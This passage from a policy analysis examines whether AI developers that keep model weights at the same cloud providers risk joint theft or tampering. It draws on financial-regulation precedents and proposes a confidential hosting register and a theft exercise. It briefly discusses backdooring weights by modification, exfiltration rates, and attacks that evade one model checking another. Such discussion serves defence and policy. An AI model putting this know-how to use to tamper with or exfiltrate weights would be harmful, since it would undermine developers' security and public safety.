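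Trout and colleagues say that insurers of AI agents now mostly avoid the problem by excluding large failures at suppliers and capping their policies in the tens of millions of dollars. Trout and colleagues would like the industry to map how many deployed agents depend on the same hyperscalers, which they say nobody tracks systematically. A similar map for theft would have to record where each developer keeps full copies of its weights and who administers the machines. Developers may be unwilling to give an insurer this information because it would be very useful to a thief.

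## Whether losing several models is worse than losing one

The argument's fourth premise is that losing several models together does more harm than losing them one at a time. Let *H*(*k*) be the harm when thieves take *k* developers' weights. Using separate providers makes joint theft rarer but gives thieves more chances to steal something, so whether it leads to less harm than sharing one provider depends on how fast *H* grows with *k*.

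### The three-times condition

Suppose every provider has the same yearly chance *c* of compromise, and a compromise always yields the weights stored there (*s* = 1). If three developers share one provider, the expected harm each year is *cH*(3). If each uses a different provider, it is

3*c*(1 − *c*)²*H*(1) + 3*c*²(1 − *c*)*H*(2) + *c*³*H*(3).

When *c* is small, this comes to about 3*cH*(1). Using separate providers therefore lowers expected harm only if *H*(3) is more than about three times *H*(1). In the table, *c* is 1% and the amounts of harm are invented.

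| How harm grows | *H*(1) | *H*(2) | *H*(3) | Expected harm, one provider | Expected harm, separate providers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further models add little | 100 | 110 | 120 | 1.20 | 2.97 |
| Each model adds the same | 100 | 200 | 300 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Each model adds more than the last | 100 | 250 | 500 | 5.00 | 3.02 |

If one stolen model gives the thief nearly everything, as in the first row, the single shared provider is much the safer arrangement.

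The condition changes when a compromise yields only some of the weights. If each developer's defences hold or fail independently, and *c* is small, separate providers are better when

3(1 − *s*)(*H*(2) − 2*H*(1)) + *s*(*H*(3) − 3*H*(1)) > 0.

At *s* = 10%, the first bracketed difference in harm has 27 times the weight of the second because thefts of three models are so rare. The choice therefore depends almost entirely on whether two stolen models do more than twice the harm of one.

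Anthropic and OpenAI do neither, because each keeps weights at several providers. If three developers all kept full copies at the same three providers, expected harm would be about three times what it would be with one shared provider, regardless of how *H* grows. The fourth premise matters for choosing a replacement for that arrangement, but it isn't needed to object to it.

### Whose harm counts

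All claims about the shape of *H* are partly conjecture, because nobody has measured even *H*(1). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025.

A theft could hurt a developer less if its rivals lost their models too, because its customers would have less reason to leave. For the industry as a whole, losing the first model may cause most of the commercial damage. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* warns that Chinese companies could use American models to train smaller, cheaper ones and undercut American firms. A cheap product derived from Claude would compete with ChatGPT as well as with Claude.

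Harm to the public includes cyberattacks, weapons development and the effects of a rival state catching up. Developers would not pay for all of this. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic told investors the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The fourth premise is most plausible and most important when it is about harm to the public, so from here on *H* means that harm unless otherwise stated.

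### Leading models as substitutes

The best models from different developers have similar overall abilities. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In late May 2026, the top models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta scored between about 155 and 159, with overlapping margins of error. That spread was about half the eight-point gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The index leaves out unreleased models, which may differ more.

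Suppose the harm is proportional to the months of progress a thief gains. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14, according to Epoch AI. A thief seven months behind the leading developer would gain seven months by stealing its model, or six by stealing the model of either of two rivals a month behind the leader. Stealing all three models would also gain seven months. At *c* = 1%, the thief's expected gain is 0.07 months a year if the three developers share a provider and about 0.19 if they use separate ones.

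This result doesn't depend on the particular numbers. If harm depends only on the best model stolen, the harms of the three separate thefts add up to at least the harm of the joint theft. So if providers are equally secure, sharing one can't be worse than using separate ones. Stealing from the leader alone would be enough to remove every developer's lead over the thief, so the fact that a joint theft would also do this doesn't make sharing a provider worse.

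Published scenarios mostly treat the leader's weights as the main target for theft. In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional account of three American developers about a month apart, China has spies in all three companies but steals only the leader's weights. The earlier *AI 2027* puts the other developers 3–9 months behind, which would make their models worth even less to a thief who could get the leader's. Both scenarios are about AI development in general and were not written to compare stealing several models with stealing one.

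Gekker and colleagues warn that a theft could erase "potentially years of technological advantage". Based on Epoch's average, China would probably gain months, but a country with no strong developer of its own could gain far more.

### How quickly stolen weights lose value

A stolen model becomes less useful to a thief as models with openly published weights catch up with it. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. That estimate used a lenient test, which counted an open model as matching an older closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of repeated statistical samples. Requiring a higher score outright raised the lag to six months.

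Newer estimates measure the lag in hacking ability. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at 6–7 months, based on GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a lag of 4–7 months for the previous version, GLM-5.2, down from 6–10 months for earlier open models. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, called GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

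The true lag may be longer than Epoch's figure of four months. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong analysis, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make it nearly eight months. Even so, free models are already useful to attackers. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each.

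Some abilities can also be copied without stealing weights. Just Security describes campaigns, disclosed in February 2026, that used fraudulent accounts to collect frontier models' answers and train other models on them. How much the campaigns gained is uncertain.

Stolen models lose value over time. This lowers *H*(1) and *H*(3) alike, so we can infer little from it about their ratio. But it does strengthen the case for a shared provider, because three models stolen together go out of date together, whereas three thefts spread over several years would each give the thief a current model and renew its advantage.

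Unreleased models may be an exception, because a thief could use one to build something better before the stolen model goes out of date. Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short post he calls hastily written, gives the example of an internal model that makes AI research five times faster. Stealing it could help a lagging country overtake the leader. But one such model might be enough, so the example mainly raises *H*(1).

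### What only a joint theft would give

The three-times condition can be met only if the models are worth more together than separately, or if defenders lose something they would have kept had one developer been unaffected.

Someone with a model's weights can test attacks on its safeguards privately, as often as they like, and then try the successful ones on the developer's public service. Each additional stolen model exposes another group of customers, so this harm probably grows roughly in proportion to the number of models, which would make the two arrangements about equal. The harm from joint theft would be more than proportional where an organisation uses one developer's model to check the work of another's, because the thief could look for an attack that gets past both. Nobody has published an estimate of how much harm this would add.

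A thief might also learn different research methods from different models and combine them. Banerjee thinks that weights reveal a model's architecture but not much else, unless the developer trained the model on its own internal documents. A commenter on his post replied that the file format and traces of training data might reveal somewhat more. A bigger danger may be that an intruder in a cloud provider also finds developers' training code and research notes, which presumably differ more between companies than the abilities of their finished models do.

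But spies have other ways to learn such things. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see technical details of many projects. In October 2026, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room.

Even if models were stolen from every leading developer, each developer would still have a working model. Defenders would lose access only if developers or governments withdrew the stolen models from service. Governments can do this. The Office of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) refers to the US administration's suspension of two Anthropic models that June. Withdrawing every leading model at once would be far more disruptive, though we can only guess whether anyone would respond to a joint theft that way.

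Defenders would still have open-weight models. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Hugging Face turned to them after the July attack because the safeguards on closed models misclassified its investigation as an attack. Open models were good enough to help in that case, but defenders would probably want something stronger against a thief with several frontier models.

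For theft alone, then, *H*(3) is probably well below three times *H*(1). The best reasons to think otherwise concern stolen research methods and organisations that use models to check one another, but there is little evidence of how large either effect is.

### Tampering with several models

A thief needs to copy only one of several similar models, but an intruder who sabotages models does much more harm by altering all of them. The first altered model may do limited harm because customers can switch to another. The harm becomes much greater when no trustworthy model is left.

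Organisations already use several suppliers as protection. In June 2026 the US defence department announced that it would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider" (Fortune, 2026). Using several developers protects the department if one fails or withdraws its service, but it would not help much if an intruder could alter their models at a shared cloud provider.

Suppose an agency runs two developers' models on each important task and investigates when they disagree. If a saboteur alters one model, the agency often notices, and the harm, *H*(1), is 10. If the saboteur makes both give the same wrong answer, the harm, *H*(2), is 100. For two developers, separate providers are better when *H*(2) is more than about twice *H*(1), and here it is ten times as large. These figures are invented, and making two different models fail in the same way would be harder than altering each separately.

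Wagner argues for keeping banks different from one another because the surviving banks can take over some of a failed bank's work. This argument applies better to tampering than to theft, since intact models could similarly take over some of a tampered model's work.

Limits on outgoing data offer little protection against tampering, since the intruder doesn't have to copy the file out. Pillar Security and Fujitsu changed 0.02% of a model in their backdoor experiment, which for a 1 TB model would be about 200 megabytes. The intruder would still need permission to change the file and a way past any cryptographic signature check, and would probably have to study the weights first to design the change.

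A developer can restore a clean copy only once it suspects tampering, and by then the damage may have spread. Anthropic warns in its filing, according to CBS News, that models which help build their successors could pass on flaws that are "difficult to detect or remediate". The warning is about accidental flaws, but a planted flaw might spread the same way.

### What different attackers want

A state that steals models to gain AI capability benefits most from the first one. The Office of Senator Banks (2026) compares stolen weights to a finished product rather than a blueprint. A second product that does the same things adds little. A state that had already broken into a provider would probably still take every model it could, because taking more would require little extra effort. Stealing three models would therefore not necessarily do three times the harm of stealing one.

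A state may also have separate ways into several developers. NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* reports that Jacob Coxon, who worked at both companies, said he was 90% sure that China has spies at both. The report gives no evidence for checking his figure. If he is right, moving the two developers to different cloud providers would remove the shared provider as a route to both but leave the spies in place.

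Criminals seeking money could sell the weights or demand a ransom. Banerjee suggests that a state might pay more than $100 million for a model, but doubts that the weights are worth that much if open models are only a couple of months behind. A buyer with one frontier model would presumably pay less for another. But three developers could each pay a ransom to keep their weights private. The industry's loss might then grow almost in proportion to the number of models, making the two hosting arrangements about equal. There is no known case to test this against.

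A saboteur who wants to disable or corrupt AI services has the most to gain from attacking several developers at once, but someone who wants a model without safeguards, for example to help make a weapon, probably needs only one.

The choice of hosting therefore depends on how common sabotage is as well as how harmful it is. Suppose that nine in ten compromises are thefts and the tenth is sabotage, that stealing three models does 1.2 times the harm of stealing one, and that tampering with one model does as much harm as stealing one. Separate providers would then lower expected harm only if tampering with all three models did more than about 19 times the harm of tampering with one. If half of all compromises were sabotage, that threshold would fall to just under five times.

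## What financial regulators learned about cloud concentration

Financial regulators were studying shared cloud providers well before anyone wrote much about where AI developers keep model weights. They started from a similar concern, that competing firms rely on the same few suppliers and one failure might hurt many of them at once. But they were mostly concerned with outages, and some of what they learned does not apply to the theft of weights.

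### What the US Treasury found

The U.S. Treasury published its study of cloud use by banks, insurers and other financial companies in February 2023. The Treasury and several other regulators had interviewed 48 outside organisations, ranging from JPMorgan Chase to Santa Cruz County Bank. AWS, Microsoft and IBM's cloud business took part, but Google is not on the list of participants. The Treasury did not attribute comments to anyone, and it often reported only that "some" or "several" institutions held a view. The interviews are therefore good evidence of what problems existed, but they reveal little about how common those problems were.

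The Treasury grouped the problems into six challenges:

1. Providers do not always give institutions enough information to judge the risks.
2. Too few people know how to set up cloud services securely, and the tools can be confusing.
3. A fault at the provider can disrupt its customers, who have limited ways to protect themselves.
4. The market is concentrated, so one incident could affect many institutions.
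5. Institutions find it hard to negotiate contracts with the few large providers.
6. Countries regulate cloud services differently, which makes it hard for international banks to use them consistently.

The Treasury's finding on concentration comes closest to the problem of joint theft. The Treasury thought that a large system failure or data breach at AWS, Microsoft or Google could affect many institutions or consumers, but it did not know how badly. It mentioned data breaches, but the three forms of incident it described were all interruptions or slowdowns, which could affect one institution that the whole system depends on, a large group of smaller institutions, or a service that many institutions use for critical work.

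Missing data was a key reason the Treasury could not say more. Regulators had no common definition of a critical cloud service and no reliable way to measure concentration, and their legal powers to collect information differed. No agency could see the whole sector. Britain and the EU had experimented with registers of financial firms' suppliers but had not found a way to avoid listing too many or too few. Some institutions did not know how many data centres they relied on until something went wrong at the provider.

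The Treasury said the danger from large providers depends on how institutions use them, so such providers are not necessarily a problem in themselves. But it pointed out that a provider often fixes a flaw either for every customer or for none, and customers can only wait until the flaw is fixed.

Using several clouds to reduce concentration looked difficult. No institution said it could run its core operations on more than one public cloud simultaneously. The clouds' identity services do not work well together, and staff who know one cloud have to learn the next. Some institutions preferred a single provider, partly because they expected work spread across several to be harder to monitor.

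In April 2022 the Treasury ran a tabletop exercise in which large financial institutions, cloud providers, regulators and law enforcement agencies talked through an imagined service interruption at a major provider of rented infrastructure. They discussed who would share information with whom and how institutions would recover. The published conclusions were modest. Existing contacts between providers and their customers are important, and the effects of such an outage on the financial sector needed more study. The Treasury also noted that the sector's emergency plans had not considered involving cloud providers directly.

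### The kind of failure regulators had in mind

In March 2021 a faulty update to Microsoft's login system caused a nearly worldwide outage of the company's cloud services. Almost all of these services relied on that system, so running them in data centres far apart did not protect them. A large AWS outage in October 2025 began when an automated system wrongly emptied the internet address record of a database service in Virginia. Many websites and apps, including those of some British banks, had problems for much of the day. In both cases customers noticed the outage quickly, and engineers corrected the fault and restored service.

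An intruder who controlled the same identity service might interrupt nothing, so a regulator who measured only hours of downtime would record none.

*The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) describes a similar blind spot in how financial firms manage the AI systems they use. British financial firms must set an "impact tolerance" for each important service, meaning the most disruption it can bear. In Shelby's example, a lending model's decisions slowly get worse, but it still answers every request on time, so the firm never exceeds a tolerance measured in hours. The theft of a developer's weights would not register on that measure either.

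### A more relaxed view, with Amazon as a sponsor

Two months after the Treasury's study, the Program on International Financial Systems, a research institute that discloses AWS as a financial sponsor, published a more reassuring one. In *Cloud Adoption in the Financial Sector and Concentration Risk*, Scott, Gulliver and colleagues (2023) argued that concentration was not new or unique to the cloud, since banks had long depended on the same few makers of chips, software and databases.

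They also argued that a shared failure need not become a financial crisis. Crises have historically begun when short-term creditors lose confidence and all withdraw their money together. An outage would add to such a run only if it made people doubt a bank's financial health. Scott and colleagues gave three examples of large failures that had no lasting effect on the financial system:

- In 2012 a software failure at the NatWest RBS group locked millions of customers out of their accounts for several days.
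- In February 2021 an error at the Federal Reserve disrupted payment services for several hours, including one that moves trillions of dollars a day.
- In July 2022 a failure at the Canadian telecoms company Rogers shut down cash machines and electronic payments at several large banks for almost a day. The estimated cost to the Canadian economy was $142 million.

These cases are decent evidence that a financial system can survive a serious operational failure, but none began at a cloud provider or involved theft.

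Scott and colleagues also cited a survey of more than 100 large banks, which had moved only 3% of their core work to the cloud. They inferred that a cloud failure could do only limited damage to the financial system. That was reasonable at the time, but the low share also made earlier cloud outages a poor test of what would happen once banks had moved more. The inference doesn't apply to frontier developers, several of which already keep their most valuable files on cloud providers' machines.

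Amazon's sponsorship is a reason to read the recommendations carefully, since some of them would suit Amazon. For example, Scott and colleagues opposed regulating cloud providers under rules written for systemically important payment and clearing companies. They argued that those rules address financial risks, such as a shortage of cash, whereas cloud providers pose technical ones. This seems right, but it is not an argument against writing new rules for technical risks.

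Scott and colleagues mostly agree with the Treasury on the facts. Both doubted that banks could switch smoothly between clouds in an emergency, and both wanted regulators to collect better data. However, the two sources are not really independent, because Scott and colleagues cited the Treasury on the difficulty of using several clouds, and the Treasury had interviewed AWS, Microsoft and the institute itself.

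In the case most relevant to model weights, state-sponsored hackers stole data from dozens of companies between about 2014 and 2018 by first breaking into the firms that remotely managed those companies' computer systems. The hackers sent deceptive emails to several of these firms, then used those firms' connections to reach their customers. A shared supplier gave the hackers a route into many companies, but using different suppliers did not guarantee safety from the same group.

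### From guidance to direct oversight

The US government has mostly relied on guidance and cooperation. In July 2024 the Treasury and an industry council released a plan for setting up cloud services securely and advice on contract terms. Nextgov's *Treasury looks to help the financial sector move to the cloud* (2024) reported that work on concentration was still to come. Rohit Chopra, then head of the US consumer finance regulator, asked whether the large providers needed stronger rules. More than two years later, regulators were still consulting on guidance about suppliers in general (Federal Reserve, *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026).

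The EU chose to oversee the suppliers directly through its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. European regulators decide which technology suppliers are critical to finance and give each one a "lead overseer", who can demand documents, carry out inspections and make recommendations, including on how to avoid single points of failure. The 2020 proposal for the law, as described by Scott and colleagues, included a fine of 1% of a supplier's average daily worldwide turnover for obstructing the overseer, such as by refusing an inspection or a follow-up report. A supplier that cooperated but rejected a recommendation would not have faced the fine.

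In November 2025 the regulators designated the first 19 suppliers, including European subsidiaries of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Clancy and Pielichata (2026) reported doubts about how much control this would give regulators over cloud providers, in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*. The same doubt would matter for theft, because a hyperscaler may run one identity service for customers everywhere, and the people responsible for it may not work for the European subsidiary.

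Britain has a similar system for suppliers it calls critical third parties. HM Treasury, the finance ministry, designates them, and the Bank of England and two other regulators oversee them. The first four, designated from 13 July 2026, were subsidiaries of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle (National Law Review, *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System*, 2026). They must test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents (Verdict, *UK to regulate major cloud firms to boost financial system resilience*, 2026). They must also keep the firms that rely on them informed during a major incident (Bank of England, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties*, 2026).

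On 17 November 2026, HM Treasury designated BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 as critical third parties, bringing the total to nine. The government expects the number to stay small, according to *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026).

All four cloud companies in the British system also hold the weights of at least one frontier developer. But the regulators oversee only particular services to the financial sector, so a developer's training machines and stored models would normally fall outside their remit. Developers might still benefit indirectly if regulators persuaded a provider to strengthen an identity service that banks share with other customers, since this would make the weights safer too. DORA requires overseers to try not to disrupt services to customers outside the financial sector, but otherwise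 does little to encourage overseers to consider them.

These rules focus heavily on outages, as one of the companies added in November illustrates. Form3, which processes payments, runs its service on several clouds at once so that payments continue if one provider fails, according to The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs* (2026). This design is sensible for payments, but an AI developer that copied it would give thieves more places to find its model weights.

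British regulators might eventually oversee AI developers too. In January 2026, a parliamentary committee recommended that HM Treasury designate the AI and cloud providers that finance depends on. After the July announcement, the committee said that as banks use more AI, specific AI firms might need to be designated, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026). It was concerned about how a major provider's failure would affect the country.

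### Which findings apply to model weights

| Finding about banks | Does it apply to stolen weights? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has the data to measure shared dependence | Yes | Public evidence firmly shows two pairs of developers sharing a provider, but there may be 13 |
| Customers have weak bargaining power | Partly | Developers spend enormous sums but also need scarce chips |
| Joint exercises are useful | Yes | Rival developers may have to warn each other quickly |
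| The provider fixes a flaw for everyone or no one | Yes | Until the repair, every developer that uses the flawed service is exposed |
| Large providers are not necessarily a problem | Yes | Much depends on who holds the keys and how harm grows with each theft |
| Moving work to another provider limits the damage | No | The thief already has a copy |
| Things return to normal afterwards | No | Nobody can recall the stolen copy |
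| Dependence is hard to map | Less so | There are only a few frontier developers |

The U.S. Treasury found that cloud providers try to avoid negotiating individual contracts because they serve so many customers. One early customer had to negotiate a notice period because the contract it was offered would have let the provider end the service without notice. Frontier AI developers are much larger customers and may have more bargaining power, but a developer that is short of chips may not want to delay a contract for months over who can inspect the key-management system.

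Regulation can make such negotiations easier. Some American institutions thought their European counterparts got audit rights more easily because European guidelines require banks to have them. A similar rule for developers would require them all to ask for the same rights, and a provider that refused every developer would lose a good deal of business.

Providers told the Treasury that repeated visits to data centres add little security and are hard to arrange safely in buildings that many customers share. Several customers could instead pay for one audit. This might suit developers particularly well, because the auditor could examine the shared systems that their weights depend on, and no developer would have to show its own defences to a rival.

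Stolen model weights can't be recovered in the way that services were in Scott and colleagues' examples. It is still worth asking, as they do, exactly how a shared failure would do more harm than the same failures one at a time. For banks, the extra harm comes from a loss of confidence that spreads. For model weights, a shared failure could plausibly do more harm if intruders tamper with several models, but the case is weak if they only copy them.

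Mapping AI developers' cloud dependence is easier than mapping banks', partly because there are fewer developers and partly because the question is simpler. A bank may use the cloud for everything from video calls to payments, and regulators have struggled to define which uses are critical. For a developer, the main questions are where full copies of the weights are held and who can read them. The public evidence on six developers fitted into a table of 17 rows. A complete list, including individual sites and subcontractors, would probably run to hundreds of rows, far fewer than the banking system would need.

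Information about so few developers is also harder to keep anonymous. A regulator can publish the share of banks that use AWS without revealing much about any one bank. If it announced that four of the five leading American developers kept weights with one provider, most informed readers could guess which four.

### What a register of hosting overlap would contain

A confidential register could replace much of the guesswork about which developers share which systems. For each place that holds a full copy of a frontier model's weights, the developer would report:

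- a code name for the model, and whether the public can use it yet;
- the company that administers the machines, including any subcontractor;
- the site or region, and whether other customers use the same equipment;
- the identity service and key-management service that control access;
- who can have the file decrypted, and whether a readable copy is in use there;
- the date, with an update whenever the developer adds or removes a location.

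The entries on identity and key services matter most. Two developers may use separate buildings at one provider but depend on the same login system. Two others may use different providers that both rent from the same third company. A list that named only each developer's provider would miss the shared login system in the first case and any overlap in the second.

Updates would have to be frequent. Anthropic has software that distributes its work among several providers' chips, so an annual filing could be wrong within weeks. A temporary copy of the weights could be as useful to a thief as a permanent one, but reporting every temporary copy would be impractical. A reasonable compromise might be to report each new site before any weights arrive there, without listing individual machines.

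Scott and colleagues suggested a central registry for banks' suppliers, and warned in a footnote that bad actors would want access to it. The danger would be greater with a registry of AI developers' cloud providers, because a thief could use it to work out which provider to attack to reach the most models. It should therefore leave out network addresses, file names and details of defences. Whoever held it should keep it off the internet and off the systems of any provider it lists.

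The holder could also answer questions without sharing the list. If a provider discovered an intruder in its identity service, it could ask which developers to warn, and the holder could contact them directly, including any the provider did not know about because they reached its machines through another company. The holder could give regulators a yearly count of how many pairs of developers shared a key service.

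A register would show whether two or 13 pairs of developers share a provider, which makes a large difference to any estimate of joint risk. It would not show how likely a breach was. Compiling it would also force each developer to find all its own copies, which might be the most immediate benefit.

### What a joint theft exercise would test

The Treasury's 2022 exercise was about restoring a service. An exercise about theft would have to start while everything still seemed to be working. One possible scenario has a provider notice that someone has used forged credentials to open storage belonging to two rival developers. The participants would then have to decide what to do about several problems:

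1. *Warning the developers.* The provider's contracts may stop it from telling one developer that the other is affected. Each developer would want to know, since it would suggest that the fault is in the provider's systems and not its own.
2. *Stopping the intruder.* Cancelling a signing key or closing outgoing connections might end the theft but also cut off banks and hospitals that use the same cloud. Somebody must have the authority to cause an outage in order to prevent a theft.
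3. *Replacing the keys.* If the intruder controls the provider's key service, new keys created there may not be safe either.
4. *Working out what has gone.* The provider may have deleted the relevant logs. Microsoft normally kept only 30 days' worth when investigators examined the 2023 email intrusion.
5. *Telling others.* The developers would have to decide when to inform governments, and whether to warn a third developer that uses the same provider but shows no sign of an intrusion.

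The organisers could measure how long the second developer waits for a warning and how much data could leave in that time. If outgoing traffic is limited to 10 megabits a second, 27 gigabytes could leave during a six-hour delay, a small part of a one-terabyte model. At 1 gigabit a second, 2.7 terabytes could leave, more than the entire model.

Talking through a scenario tests people's decisions but not the technical defences. A more demanding exercise would place a dummy file the size of a model in each developer's storage and pay testers to steal the files, giving them some of the provider's own access at the start. Even a few such tests would give better evidence than we have now of how often a compromise leads to stolen weights, though the results would be too sensitive to publish in detail.

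Cloud providers might resist a simulated theft. Some financial institutions told the Treasury that providers gave only limited help when customers wanted to test their recovery plans directly. One institution could not check whether its backup region would cope if many other customers moved there at the same time. A simulated theft would require more from the provider, because the testers would be attacking systems that its other customers also rely on. The testers could reduce the danger by attacking a copy of the provider's management systems, but the copy might not have the same faults.

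### Whether any AI rule requires either

No major AI law or code appears to require a register of hosting overlap or a joint theft exercise. The closest thing to a register is a measure in the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show they comply with the AI Act. Signatories are supposed to keep a secure internal record of every device and location that stores unreleased weights, or achieve the same aim in another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, so much of the information for a register may already exist. But each company keeps its own record, and nobody is responsible for comparing them.

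Other laws also regulate each developer separately. California requires large frontier developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights, and the Illinois law that takes effect in January 2027 requires them to guard against theft and tampering. Two developers could comply with both laws and still rely on the same key service without knowing it.

Shelby describes a similar gap in financial firms, where different staff usually handle AI rules and resilience rules. AI rules mainly cover whether a system is safe, fair and accurate, while resilience rules cover whether a service can continue when something fails. Joint theft fits neither category, because the models may be safe in the developers' hands and the service may never stop.

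The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, might be suited to organising an exercise. Its members include Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and they have agreed to share information about threats and security flaws. It doesn't seem to have announced an exercise rehearsing a theft from several members at once. The US cybersecurity agency CISA came closer in June 2024, when it brought together more than 50 specialists from government and industry to practise responding to a security incident in an AI system. That exercise was voluntary, and its published aims concerned cooperation on AI incidents in general.

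A government body may be better placed than an industry group to hold the register, because the forum's members include the providers whose weaknesses the register would reveal. Financial regulators also have long experience of keeping competitors' secrets, but much less of protecting files that a foreign intelligence service would badly want, so they might need help from a security agency.

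## What separation and diversification would cost

Giving each developer its own cloud provider is one of the more expensive protections against joint theft, because a developer that moves has to replace the chips, contracts, software and sales channels it has built around its present providers. Moving the weights adds little to the bill. Sending a 2-terabyte model out of a cloud costs $180 at $0.09 a gigabyte, a common list price. At the $3.1 billion a month that Anthropic expects to pay SpaceXAI, $180 rents the chips for less than a fifth of a second.

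### Five ways to arrange the weights

The table compares five options for three developers, using invented assumptions throughout. Every provider or site has a 1% chance of a serious outage each year. The yearly chance of compromise is 1% for a hyperscaler and 2% for a developer's own site. An isolated facility protects the model weights in four out of five compromises of the provider around it, and customer-held keys combined with confidential computing protect them in half. Each developer's defences hold or fail independently of the others'.

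| Option | One developer's chance of theft | Two or more developers lose weights | All of a developer's sites have an outage | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full copies at the same three providers | 2.97% | 2.97% | 0.0001% | Several sets of software and specialists |
| One provider per developer | 1% | 0.03% | 1% | Unused contracts, porting, lost sales |
| Each developer's own data centre | 2% | 0.12% | 1% | Buildings, power, years of work |
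| Isolated facilities inside one shared provider | 0.2% | 0.1% | 1% | Idle chips, slower work |
| Copies at two shared providers, with customer-held keys and confidential computing | 1% | 1% | 0.01% | Slower chips, mainly in training |

Isolated facilities look best against theft in the table only because of the assumption that they usually work. A separate building would not be enough to prevent theft if it still relied on the provider's ordinary login system.

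Developers can also combine the options, for example by keeping an unreleased model in an isolated facility while selling older models through several clouds.

Anthropic and OpenAI already have something close to full copies at several providers, and even that costs money to maintain. All the financial institutions that the U.S. Treasury interviewed had to retrain or hire staff to manage the cloud, and some thought each extra cloud brought large fixed costs of employing developers, engineers and risk specialists.

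Suppose using an extra cloud requires 100 specialists who cost $1 million each a year. That is $100 million, or 1% of a $10 billion computing bill. A frontier developer can afford this but may struggle to find the people. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, so 100 specialists would be nearly 2% of its staff.

### Contracts that Anthropic cannot leave

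Anthropic must pay most of its large suppliers even if it stops using them. The table is based mainly on Tom's Hardware's summary of the October filing.

| Supplier | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|
| Google, Amazon | Only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and does not put it right |
| Microsoft | The same, or for capacity that Microsoft does not deliver |
| Broadcom (leased equipment) | Only after a default |
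| Nscale | After a serious breach, or if it misses delivery or availability targets |
| Lambda | After a serious breach or missed milestones; either side can end $34.9 billion of the deal if Lambda does not secure its site in time |
| SpaceXAI | On 90 days' notice, once the initial periods end in January and March 2027 |

If Anthropic moved everything to Amazon now, it would still owe Google and Microsoft a combined total of at least $166 billion, minus what it has already spent. If it moved everything to Google instead, it would owe Amazon and Microsoft at least $155 billion. According to Anthropic's draft prospectus, as quoted by CNA, if its spending with Google falls short, "we must pay Google the difference", and similar terms apply to Amazon.

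Anthropic could wait for the contracts to end, which would take until 2033 for Microsoft and Google and 2036 for Amazon. It could also keep using the capacity for work that doesn't involve its best models, such as preparing data or running older versions of Claude. This would waste much less money, but only if Anthropic had enough such work to fill the machines.

The exception is SpaceXAI. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) calculates that if Anthropic gave notice on the first possible day, the contracts would end in late April and late June 2027. The easiest supplier to leave is therefore one that trains a competing model in the same data centres. But SpaceXAI can also end the contracts on 90 days' notice, so moving everything there would be risky for Anthropic.

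Ninety days is fast compared with banks' plans for leaving a cloud provider, most of which the Treasury found would take months to years. A slow move also increases security risk, because the old and new providers both hold the model weights until it is finished.

### Chips, software and scarce capacity

The same weights can run on many kinds of chip, but for each chip family engineers have to write and tune low-level software, decide how to divide the model among thousands of chips, and check that small differences in arithmetic have not changed the model's behaviour. Anthropic has already done much of this work for Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips, so moving should be easier for it than for a developer that has used only one family. Even so, Anthropic says moving its work to other providers would be "costly, time-consuming" and could make its computing less efficient, according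 to Hindustan Times.

A small loss of efficiency costs far more than the transfer fee. If a model runs 10% less efficiently after a move, a developer with a $10 billion computing bill needs about $1 billion more capacity to do the same work.

The chips a developer leaves behind may also be hard for others to use. According to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*, Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA said leasing Google's specialised chips to someone else is riskier than leasing Nvidia's because fewer customers can run their software on them. Google could use the chips for Gemini, but Anthropic would still have to find replacements elsewhere.

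Replacement computing capacity is scarce. According to Infobae's account of the filing, Anthropic's $5 billion of short-term computing "currently costs much more" than its long-term contracts. Hindustan Times reports that Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co., which makes the chips, has at times been unable to meet demand. A single provider may not have enough spare capacity for a whole frontier developer at any price.

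Scarcity also raises the cost of any safeguard that slows chips down. Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on serving paying customers in the first half of 2026. A safeguard that used up 3% of that capacity would cost about $70 million if Anthropic could buy replacements. If it could not, and sales fell in proportion, it would lose about $490 million of revenue.

### Sales through rival clouds

A developer that left two of the three hyperscalers might also lose the customers who buy its models through them. Cloud resale made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 (about $7.8 billion of $16.3 billion), up from 11% in 2023.

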